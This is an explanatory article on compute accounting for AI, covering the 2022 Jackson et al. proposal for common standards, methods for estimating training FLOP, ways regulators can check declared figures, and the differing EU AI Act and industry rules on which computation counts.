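# Compute accounting for AI: the 2022 proposal for common standards and the rules that followed

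## The 2022 proposal for compute accounting standards

Compute accounting means measuring, recording and reporting computing power by consistent rules, so that figures from different projects or companies are comparable. Most of the interest in it concerns the training of AI models. A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these through a very large number of calculations until the function performs well on its training data. Researchers call the computing power used for this "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

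*Compute Governance Literature Review* lists three senses of "compute": the total number of operations behind a model, the number a machine can perform each second, and the hardware itself. The total is measured in FLOP and the rate in FLOP/s. In *Please Report Your Compute* (2023), the research group Epoch AI put the training compute of the Perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1958, at about 700,000 FLOP and that of OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twenty orders of magnitude more. Training compute doubled about every 20 months at first, then about every six months once deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took hold.

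### The article and its two reasons

Around the end of November 2022, four researchers called for common standards for tracking compute. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, published their article, *Compute Accounting Principles Can Help Reduce AI Risks*. The approximate date comes from the article's place in the site's index, next to that month's news round-up. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also hosts the full text. CSET's notice of the article lists three of its own researchers, Krystal Jackson, Karson Elmgren and Jacob Feldgoise, and a coauthor, Andrew Critch. Jackson was a visiting junior fellow on CSET's CyberAI project, and Elmgren, according to Tech Policy Press, was a research analyst on the centre's AI assessment team.

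Jackson and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting standards. The first was that organisations would manage their compute budgets better with established practices to follow, and executives could measure compute, divide it among departments and check how each department used it. The second was responsible oversight of AI "in every area of the economy". They had in mind developers, policymakers, academics and civil society groups, who all have some reason to want to know how much compute is used, because compute is a business resource, uses a lot of energy and is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

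Many large companies had already built internal systems that logged compute by project, and Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure gave customers tools to track their own usage. But these systems were inconsistent, and records could differ even between divisions of a single company. This made usage hard to audit and left researchers and governments without good data on how compute relates to AI progress and its effects. The 2022 proposal aimed for a standard that applied across industries, so that the top lines of a bank's compute account could be compared with those of a car maker's.

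### The comparison with financial accounts

The 2022 proposal used financial accounting as its model. It noted that companies buy accounting software instead of creating their own. These programs work with any bank, so a company with accounts at several banks can combine everything in one set of books under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the rules for company accounts in the United States. Investors and lenders can then compare firms, and the resulting trust has economic value because it lets well-informed deals go ahead.

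The analogy combines shared data formats with accounting principles, but one can exist without the other. Banks and software firms share data formats that let a program read statements from several sources and add them up. GAAP is a set of principles that determine, for example, in which year a firm may book the revenue from a three-year contract. A firm can merge its bank data flawlessly and still publish misleading profits. GAAP was created in response to misleading reporting, according to SF Magazine's *Generally Accepted Algorithmic Principles*, a March 2022 proposal to apply the GAAP model to the design of business algorithms.

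Principles also need someone to maintain them and someone to require their use. *Financial Assurance*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, describes how this works in the United States. A standards-setting body develops the principles, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, has the authority to recognise them as "generally accepted". By law, it may do so only if the body meets certain criteria, which include considering the need to keep the standards current as business changes. Public companies must then follow the principles in their financial reports and pay outside auditors to check those reports.

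Compute in 2022 met few of these conditions. It did have a unit, FLOP, which researchers already favoured, but reported figures still needed qualification. *Please Report Your Compute* notes that some people counted multiply-adds, each worth about two FLOP, that others counted petaFLOP/s-days, each worth about 10²⁰ FLOP, and that a chip's peak speed changes with the number format it uses. Epoch AI also found that software for counting operations during a run sometimes over- or undercounted. The larger companies kept internal records, but there was no shared rule on which work belongs in the total, no recognised body to write one, no general duty to publish and no routine outside audit. Even academics rarely disclosed their compute. Epoch AI examined the prize-winning and honourably mentioned papers from three leading AI conferences of 2021 and found none that stated it unambiguously.

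Jackson and colleagues did not discuss a further advantage of money, which is that the other party to almost every payment also records it, so an auditor can check one record against the other. Rented compute can be checked in much the same way, because the cloud provider keeps its own log. When a company trains on its own chips, there is no counterparty to keep a second record.

### Tools for companies

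The article lists four uses for a standard and pairs each with a request to researchers. The first is everyday business use. Jackson and colleagues argued that small companies should be able to adopt public best practices and ready-made tools that work with any supplier. They also wanted cloud providers to issue usage reports in one format, so that a customer of several providers could track all its usage together. They asked researchers for general-purpose open-source software, because many existing tools only estimated compute instead of measuring it, and others worked only with one vendor's products.

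Bills now have a common format called FOCUS, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification. The FinOps Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for people who manage technology spending, began work on it in 2023. According to the foundation's *FOCUS Specification*, version 1.0 let customers merge billing data from several cloud providers without a proprietary translation scheme. The project's steering committee ratified version 1.4 on June 4, 2026. Alpay and Cowsert (2026) describe some of its rules in *Introducing FOCUS 1.4*. A prepaid commitment and the charges it covers must come to the same total whether one adds up the billed cost or the effective cost. The rules also prevent double counting when a customer merges datasets, by giving an effective cost of zero to any charge from a party that did not originate the usage data.

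FOCUS therefore meets the 2022 request only in part, because it standardises the reporting of costs and billable units but not of computation. Under the FinOps Foundation's guide to AI services, a provider records a purchase of a million input tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with the quantity in one column and a unit of its choice in another. The guide's mapping has no entry for FLOP. Two providers may each bill a million tokens for models of very different sizes, which perform very different amounts of arithmetic. A bill for chip-hours comes closer to measuring computation, since customers can use it to estimate FLOP themselves. FOCUS leaves data centre spending to later versions, an omission that matters because some of the largest developers train on their own hardware.

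The industry is focused on cost. Companies were struggling to apply consistent financial controls to token-based services and to clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, according to SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026). Older billing frameworks covered neither. Version 1.5 of FOCUS is planned to cover token economics. TechTarget reported in June 2026 that the Linux Foundation also intended to launch a Tokenomics Foundation, whose work would include standards for managing AI spending. Anthropic's *Compute Accountant* (2026), a job advertisement from April, is likewise for a role in the financial accounting of compute costs. These efforts address the article's first reason, managing budgets, but do little for the second.

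### Environmental impact

Jackson and colleagues expected a standard to help organisations measure the environmental effects of their work more precisely and weigh energy use against performance. They noted that cheaper computing had opened AI to more people and had also raised the risk of high-carbon projects. They asked for research on where energy is used in developing a model, because developers who report on a final training run usually leave out the earlier runs and the source of the electricity.

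Others have repeated the call. ITIF's *NIST should develop energy transparency standards for AI models*, which draws on work the Washington think tank published in January 2024, asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a recommended method with the Department of Energy, perhaps a set of benchmark tests and hardware that would give comparable results across models. Jhaveri and Palat (2025), in *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, complained that the United States still had no standard metrics by June 2025. The usual measure, Power Usage Effectiveness, divides the power that enters a data centre by the power that reaches the computers. A ratio near 1 means that little power goes to cooling and other overheads. It doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do with the power they receive, so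 a cluster with a good ratio of 1.1 may still be wasteful. Detecting that waste requires a count of the computation as well as the electricity, and a compute standard would supply the count of computation.

Jhaveri and Palat also cite a case in which reported emissions depend almost entirely on the accounting rule. Meta's data centre operations in 2022 came to 273 metric tons of carbon dioxide when the company took credit for purchases of clean power, and to more than 3.8 million when an outside analysis used the actual mix of fuels on the grid. A standard that set the unit but not this rule would still have allowed both figures.

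As of mid-2025, the remedies were still at the planning stage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing standards on energy, water and materials in AI, and members of Congress had introduced a bill in 2024 for measurement standards and voluntary reporting. Jhaveri and Palat wanted a voluntary programme followed by a mandatory one, which might cover data centres above 10 megawatts and developers who train models using more than a specified amount of compute. Applying the compute threshold would require an agreed way to count compute.

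### Access to compute

A common measure would also show who has compute and who lacks it. This was meant to help policymakers decide whether to widen access, and the proposal cited the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American plan to provide researchers with computing power and other tools. It also called for research into the barriers to fair access and the best ways to measure the gaps.

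NAIRR has since started as a pilot, in which the US government works with 26 corporate and nonprofit partners, according to Lawfare. A CSET estimate of the pilot's compute illustrates what tracking involves. CSET's analysts converted the first six resources to a common scale and estimated their combined speed at roughly 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This figure depends on their choice to use the speed of the tensor cores, the parts of a chip best suited to AI. After accounting for how long the resources were available, they estimated a total of about 3.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some ten days at full capacity. That is between a ninth and a sixth of the published estimates for training GPT-4 alone, which range from 2.1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

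Compute may not be the resource researchers most lack. Micah Musser and colleagues at CSET surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers for an April 2023 brief and found that compute was not their main or only constraint, and that more of them pointed to talent. The result is worth taking seriously, but people tend to choose projects that fit the machines they have, and a survey of existing researchers will miss some of the work that nobody attempted.

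### Larger models and the request to standards bodies

The last of the four uses concerns risk, which is also the subject of the paper's title. As AI systems grow, they can show emergent capabilities, which are abilities absent from smaller models. Jackson and colleagues thought these might bring new dangers, so they said organisations should consider extra safeguards and testing for larger systems. A consistent count of training compute would let organisations match their precautions to a model's scale, both internally and across several organisations. Jackson and colleagues also asked for more research on how compute relates to capability in different types of model, but they did not specify the size at which the extra care should begin.

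The 2022 proposal's main request was that NIST, ISO and the IEEE, an engineers' professional association that also writes technical standards, work with the large companies that already track compute internally to produce a standard that businesses everywhere could use. Starting from systems that work is sensible, but it would give the firms with the most to disclose a large part in deciding what form disclosure takes.

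The proposal contains no unit of measurement, no rule for which computation to include, no threshold and no disclosure requirement. Its remark about earlier training runs comes closest to an inclusion rule, but it only describes gaps in energy research. The proposal left open how best to set a standard, and the question stayed open for some time. In July 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one from an industry body and one in draft form.

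### Reports by researchers and registers of chips

In 2023, Epoch AI made its own appeal in *Please Report Your Compute*, asking machine learning researchers and engineers to state in their publications the total FLOP used to train a system. The main figure should cover the final training run. The paper concedes that including earlier experiments and the search for good settings would be more rigorous, but also harder. Reporting only the training time and hardware would not be enough. Epoch AI wanted the makers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, which researchers use to build models, to add an automatic FLOP counter. Until then, researchers could estimate the total from the model's design or from the hardware and training time.

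The reasons were largely scientific. Other teams need to know what it would take to repeat an experiment, and Epoch AI stressed that regular reporting would help separate the gains that come from scale from those that come from better algorithms. The group also thought the figures could be useful in regulation, such as for a special review of models above a certain amount of training compute. The appeal has the unit and simple inclusion rule that the article by Jackson and colleagues lacks, but its purpose is narrower because it covers one figure in a paper rather than a set of company accounts. It also relied on voluntary reporting. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in the field, encouraged authors to report compute but typically required only a description of the hardware and training setup.

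In October 2022, people working on AI governance were also discussing a way to account for the chips themselves. Each regulated chip would have a unique number, and holders would have to tell a regulator in real time who possessed it. They would face penalties for undeclared or unauthorized transfers. The precedents are mostly controls on fissile material and firearms and the registration of cars and land, rather than bookkeeping.

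A chip register resembles a company's balance sheet, which lists what it owns on a given day, while a record of training runs resembles a breakdown of its spending by project. The register can be used to estimate the most computation a training run could use. At the speed in CSET's estimate, 5,000 H100 chips running nonstop for a year would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so no training run on those chips could use more than that in a year. The register would not show whether the owner had trained one big model, trained a hundred small ones, or only used the chips to answer customers' queries. A developer that rents its chips might not appear in the register at all.

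## How training compute is calculated and checked

Running nonstop at full speed for a year would give the most computing a group of chips could do in that time. No training run reaches this limit, because chips sit idle while they wait for data or for other chips, and some break down. Developers estimate training compute in one of two ways. They can start from the chips' maximum output and correct for these losses, or they can count the arithmetic needed to train the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also describe them and explain how developers should estimate the figure under the EU AI Act.

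### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved in practice. N × L is the total chip time, which developers often report in GPU-hours. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

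Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs, because chip makers publish peak speeds and operators log their chips and hours. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time moving data through memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish.

One example in the annex to the guidelines is a language model with a billion parameters whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The European Commission used a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and assumed 50% utilisation because none was reported, which gave an estimate of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 40% would have lowered the estimate by a fifth.

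### Counting from the model

The architecture-based estimate needs no information about chips. For most large language models it comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all of the work. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, adds four more because it does a calculation of the same size twice, once to find how the error depends on each parameter and once to carry the error back to the previous layer. If a developer freezes some parameters, the first of these calculations isn't needed for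 them, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for them instead of six.

D, the number of training tokens, counts a token each time it is used. One model in the annex trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A developer knows D and P, the number of parameters, from the training plan and can calculate the total compute before the run begins, whereas a hardware-based estimate made in advance depends on a forecast of utilisation.

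For mixture-of-experts models, P has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. These models contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about thirty times as much.

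Long inputs cause an error in the other direction. The short formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones in the same input. In an input of n tokens, each token has n/2 predecessors on average. Each comparison takes about 4d operations, where d is the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). Attention therefore takes about 2dn operations per token in each layer of the forward pass. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, which account for another 24d² operations per token. Attention thus adds a fraction of roughly n/(12d) to the total, and including the backward pass doesn't change that fraction. The short formula is accurate enough when inputs are much shorter than 12d tokens.

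The guidelines contain a similar condition, but it compares a twelfth of the input length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. This looks like a mistake, because the condition would exclude nothing in practice. A model with a billion parameters would meet it even with inputs of nearly 12 billion tokens.

### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model to allow both calculations. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

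6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the total that Meta reports. A more detailed calculation, which Erben and colleagues cite, includes attention and gives a higher total of 4.06 × 10²⁵. Most of the training used inputs of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used inputs of about 131,000. The model's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4% to the compute for the short inputs and 67% for the long ones, or 7% overall.

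For the hardware-based estimate, the model card Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole model family, gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. The Llama Team measured a utilisation of 38% to 43% at different stages, and 41% in the main configuration with 16,384 chips:

(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is 19% above the short formula's result and 11% above the detailed count. Interruptions may explain part of the difference. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and useful training took up a little over 90% of the elapsed time. If the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages and the 41% applies only while the chips were working, the estimate falls to about 4.1 × 10²⁵, very close to the detailed count.

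But the two estimates are not fully independent. The 41% is "model FLOP utilisation", which is the number of operations the model's design requires divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time, as Nvidia explains in its benchmarking instructions for this model. The hardware-based estimate adds an independent record of chips and hours, but it also relies on a count from the architecture, so an error in that count would carry over.

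### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and the R² was 0.897. The high R² means the methods largely agree on which models used more compute. It is less informative about any single model, because training compute varies so widely across models that two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two with little effect on the overall correlation. The sample also excludes developers who don't disclose these details.

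The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, this mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but the choice makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, both means are about 4.1 × 10²⁵. Reporting both figures is more useful than averaging them, because an error in one estimate carries into the mean, while a large gap between the two gives the regulator a reason to ask questions.

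The European Commission did not adopt this requirement and lets developers choose their method. Experts disagree about which is better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of leading AI developers, calls the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique and does not reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. However, it cannot separate jobs that share a chip, which is a problem if the law counts some activities and leaves out others. Detailed logs would also be unwieldy. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

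### Margins of error and numerical precision

The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the small normalisation steps between layers. The European Commission asks that the estimate be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. The Commission's margin is wider because it has to cover uncertain inputs as well as shortcuts in the arithmetic, since some developers must make their estimate before training ends. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives a total about 6% below the detailed count, which is slightly outside the Forum's limit and well within the Commission's.

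Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 can both satisfy the 30% margin, provided the true value lies between them. Near a legal limit, an error within this margin can put the reported figure on the wrong side. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be just over 10²⁵, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Chips perform operations on short, imprecise numbers faster than on long, precise ones. Nvidia lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. The Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all count each operation equally, whatever its precision, on the grounds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with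 16-bit numbers and the same total FLOP.

Under this rule, the architecture-based formula is the same for every format. In the hardware-based formula, H must be the peak speed for the format the developer used, and confusing BF16 with FP8 changes the result by a factor of two. The same chips, running for the same time at the same utilisation, therefore produce twice as much reported compute in FP8 as in BF16.

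Erben and colleagues depart from equal counting in one case. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for an experimental design with 1-bit parameters. They get this figure by dividing 6 by the design's energy saving, a factor of about 38. But using less energy does not mean performing fewer operations, and equal counting deliberately ignores how much energy each operation uses.

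### Checking a declared figure

A regulator can easily repeat a developer's multiplication, but the inputs come from the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all three relied on self-reported compute and that none had established an independent technical way to check it.

The simplest check is to compare the two estimates. To do this, the regulator needs the number of chips, hours and utilisation for one estimate, and the parameters and tokens for the other. The AI Act lets the European Commission request this information. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Agreement between the estimates doesn't prove that the company is honest, because it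 supplies all the inputs. Metered electricity use would be a useful third source. The power figures on Meta's model card would not help, because they give each chip's rated maximum, and energy use calculated from them only restates the chip-hours.

For rented compute, the cloud provider's log is a more independent source. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "compute accounting" more narrowly, to mean estimating how much compute a customer has consumed on a particular cluster. Billing data show which chips a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying that chip time by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation gives the customer's total compute budget, which is an upper limit for any single training run. Measurements from the chips themselves make the estimate more precise. To attribute the compute to one run, the provider also has to distinguish training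 from other work. Classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy in research settings, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a classification triggers a report to a regulator.

Ansari rates these records as usable now. But they cover one provider at a time, and they are much less useful as outside evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same company. European regulators would also need cooperation from other governments to access records from the roughly three quarters of data centres that are outside Europe.

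A third check uses the model's performance. Language models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows, so a regulator can estimate compute from test results without seeing any trade secrets. A score far higher than the declared compute would suggest can justify an investigation, but it cannot establish how much compute the developer used, because good training data can also raise scores with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on high-quality synthetic data, which added only about 2% to its compute.

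Employees may know things that no outside measurement would reveal. To come forward, they need confidential channels and protection from retaliation. The AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds whistleblower protection in five. A regulator cannot take a lack of reports as confirmation that a compute figure is correct, because a report requires someone who knows the figure is false and chooses to speak.

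Stronger checks exist mainly as proposals. Three of the eight proposals would have inspectors rerun declared workloads to check whether the declarations were true. Another idea is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations as they happen. H100 chips already have performance counters, but their designers meant them for debugging. According to Ansari, secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

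A regulator could check every declared figure perfectly and still miss training runs that developers had not declared. To find them, it would have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, locates only 15% of the chips.

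## Which computation is included in the total

Even a regulator who knew the location of every chip would need a rule for which operations to count toward a given model. In addition to the training run, developers generate training data with other models, train versions they later abandon, and repeat calculations to save memory. Four texts from 2024 and 2025 contain rules for this extra work, and their totals for the same project can differ by a factor of more than four.

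The oldest of the four documents discussed here is the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief of May 2024, *Measuring Training Compute*. The European Commission addressed which computation to count in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, and Erben and colleagues proposed their own test in a study for the Joint Research Centre. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, is not tied to any particular law. Its principles are meant to stop developers from gaming the count without discouraging work on safety.

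The AI Act's explanatory preamble defines cumulative training compute as the computation used across activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This definition leaves a lot of room for disagreement, so the Commission and the Joint Research Centre study both had to interpret it.

### One project under four sets of rules

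Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the pre-training and post-training of a language model. Some of the training data is private synthetic data, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate. The developer generated it with a closed teacher model that it had earlier trained using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Recomputation to save memory took another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and discarded branches took 3 × 10²⁴. Together these come to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

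| Activity (FLOP) | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training (8 × 10²⁴) | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data (2.5 × 10²⁴) | Not mentioned | Counted, with rejected samples | Excluded if reusable | Counted |
| Training a closed teacher (2 × 10²⁵) | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
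| Discarded branches (3 × 10²⁴) | Excluded | Not named; treated here as excluded research | Excluded | Depends on the version |
| Recomputation (1.5 × 10²⁴) | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Safety-only work (none here) | Not mentioned | Testing excluded, training counted | No special exemption | Excluded if justified |
| **Total** | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ or 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

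Only the Commission's total and the two from Casper and colleagues exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's total is 5% above the threshold, a margin much smaller than the permitted 30% error.

Some of these totals depend on how one interprets a document that does not mention a type of computation. The Forum does not mention synthetic data or teachers, so its figure assumes that both are left out. If it counted the synthetic data, its total would equal the Commission's. The Commission does not name discarded branches, but it excludes exploratory research. Counting the branches would raise its total to 1.35 × 10²⁵, which is on the same side of the threshold. Erben and colleagues have no rule for recomputation, but their formulas leave it out, because the architecture-based one assumes a single forward pass per token and their utilisation figure depends on tokens processed.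 Adding it would give 9.5 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. The total for Casper and colleagues assumes that none of the post-training in the example served only to reduce risk.

### The test based on the model's state

Erben and colleagues presume that all computation counts if it directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they have the developer count computation if it updates the parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

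The proposal's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, guided by its neural network's predictions. The result of the search then became a training example for the same network. The search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, more than 500 times the roughly 10¹¹ FLOP used to train on that move, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Searching doesn't update any parameters, but it is included under the second question because the examples reflected what the network could do at that moment and would have lost much of their value for training a different one.

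The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning in which a language model trains on its own attempts at a problem. A dataset that another model generated in advance is different, because any number of developers can train on it.

The test becomes very detailed when training has many steps. Erben and colleagues apply it to Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Writing and grading the answers doesn't count, since other projects could reuse them. But a developer would have to count the passes in which an earlier copy of the model assigned probabilities to those answers, because the probabilities are useful only for that model. Those passes and the training on the pairs together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers skip detailed tracking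 of operations that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This would avoid much pointless bookkeeping, although 20% is enough to determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

### Synthetic data

The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data that the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total includes the computation used to generate all 100, because the developer could not have selected the 10 without the others.

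In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft had called for the removal of any requirement to track the computation used to generate synthetic data. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 23 June 2025, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbying. Microsoft argued that this computation has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix. It said that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the mix, and that isolating the computation behind the part that does is technically infeasible.

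The Commission's final rule avoids some of this difficulty because developers count the whole batch and don't need to separate out the samples they kept. But the rule excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples therefore counts the computation for all of them if it keeps 10, but for none if it discards all 100 as a failed experiment. The total can depend heavily on where one batch ends and the next experiment begins, which can be determined only from the developer's own records.

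Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data for reasons close to Microsoft's. The number of rejected samples varies so much that the same training example could have taken very different amounts of computation to produce. Developers also buy data or generate it with other companies' models, and may be unable to find out how much computation was used. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed. Erben and colleagues also worry about treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

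These are good reasons to expect rough figures, but weaker reasons to leave the computation out. Synthetic data can make a model much more capable, and the AI Act's preamble includes its generation in the computation to be counted. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach conflicts with the preamble. Following it would raise their total for the invented project to 1.05 × 10²⁵. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), the April draft from the Commission's AI enforcement office, handled bought data more practically by letting developers make a reasonable estimate and document their method.

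The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, partly because records of their origin are often poor and partly because anyone can already use them. However, they suggest that regulators may want a developer to count resources that it released itself shortly before the project, for example within the previous six months. The Commission's annex has no such safeguard, so the developer in the example could bring its total down to 8 × 10²⁴ by publishing its synthetic dataset, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

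### Teacher models and the distillation dispute

Training the teacher model takes more compute than any other item in the invented project. In distillation, a student model learns from the teacher's outputs and can reach a given level of ability with much less training than it would otherwise need. Casper and colleagues argue that leaving the teacher out of the count makes a capable model appear to have needed little compute, and they call this the distillation loophole. They doubt that an accounting standard can be very effective if it leaves this loophole open.

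Casper and colleagues credit the European Commission with counting teacher models, but their comparison used its draft guidelines. In that draft, the AI Office proposed counting activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", such as synthetic data generation, but its passage on what to count did not mention teachers by name. The final guidelines mention them and exclude the computation used to train them, but still count the computation a teacher uses to generate private data. The Commission now disagrees with Casper and colleagues about whether to count the teacher's training.

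Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They write that DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, whose training the budget leaves out. DeepSeek's reports support this only in part. In its V3 report, from December 2024, DeepSeek describes using reasoning data from an internal model of the R1 series and states that the cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 on V3's base model, so the released R1 cannot have been V3's teacher. The teacher was an earlier model whose training the budget leaves out, and the V3 report gives no figure for that training.

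Erben and colleagues leave out the teacher's training because they see no reliable way to work out how much of it reaches the student. The problem is worst when the teacher belongs to another company, but it also arises when the developer owns both models. If the developer in the example distilled five students from its teacher, the approach of Casper and colleagues would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to each, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP of teacher training, five times what the chips performed. Financial accountants use allocation rules to divide a cost shared by several products, but the seven principles contain no such rule. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead of single models, which would remove most of the double counting.

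Whether Erben and colleagues count the teacher's computation in distillation also depends on what the teacher supplies. If it writes text, they treat the text as reusable data and exclude the computation that produces it. If it supplies "soft labels", which are its probabilities for every possible next token, they include the computation because they consider soft labels specific to the model in training. However, a developer can store the probabilities for a fixed set of texts and reuse them for another student. The study lists distillation among its unsolved problems.

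A related disagreement concerns models built by combining the parameters of existing ones. If a developer joined ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would add up the training computation of all ten and get 10²⁶ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would do the same if the developer then trained the combined model further. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten training totals, 10²⁵ FLOP, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities that the parts already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, but they had seen no evidence of developers doing so.

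### Discarded branches and recomputation

Developers often train several versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the abandoned versions out of the total because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare these versions to published research, which also helps later models but is not counted in their totals. The European Commission similarly excludes computation that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it.

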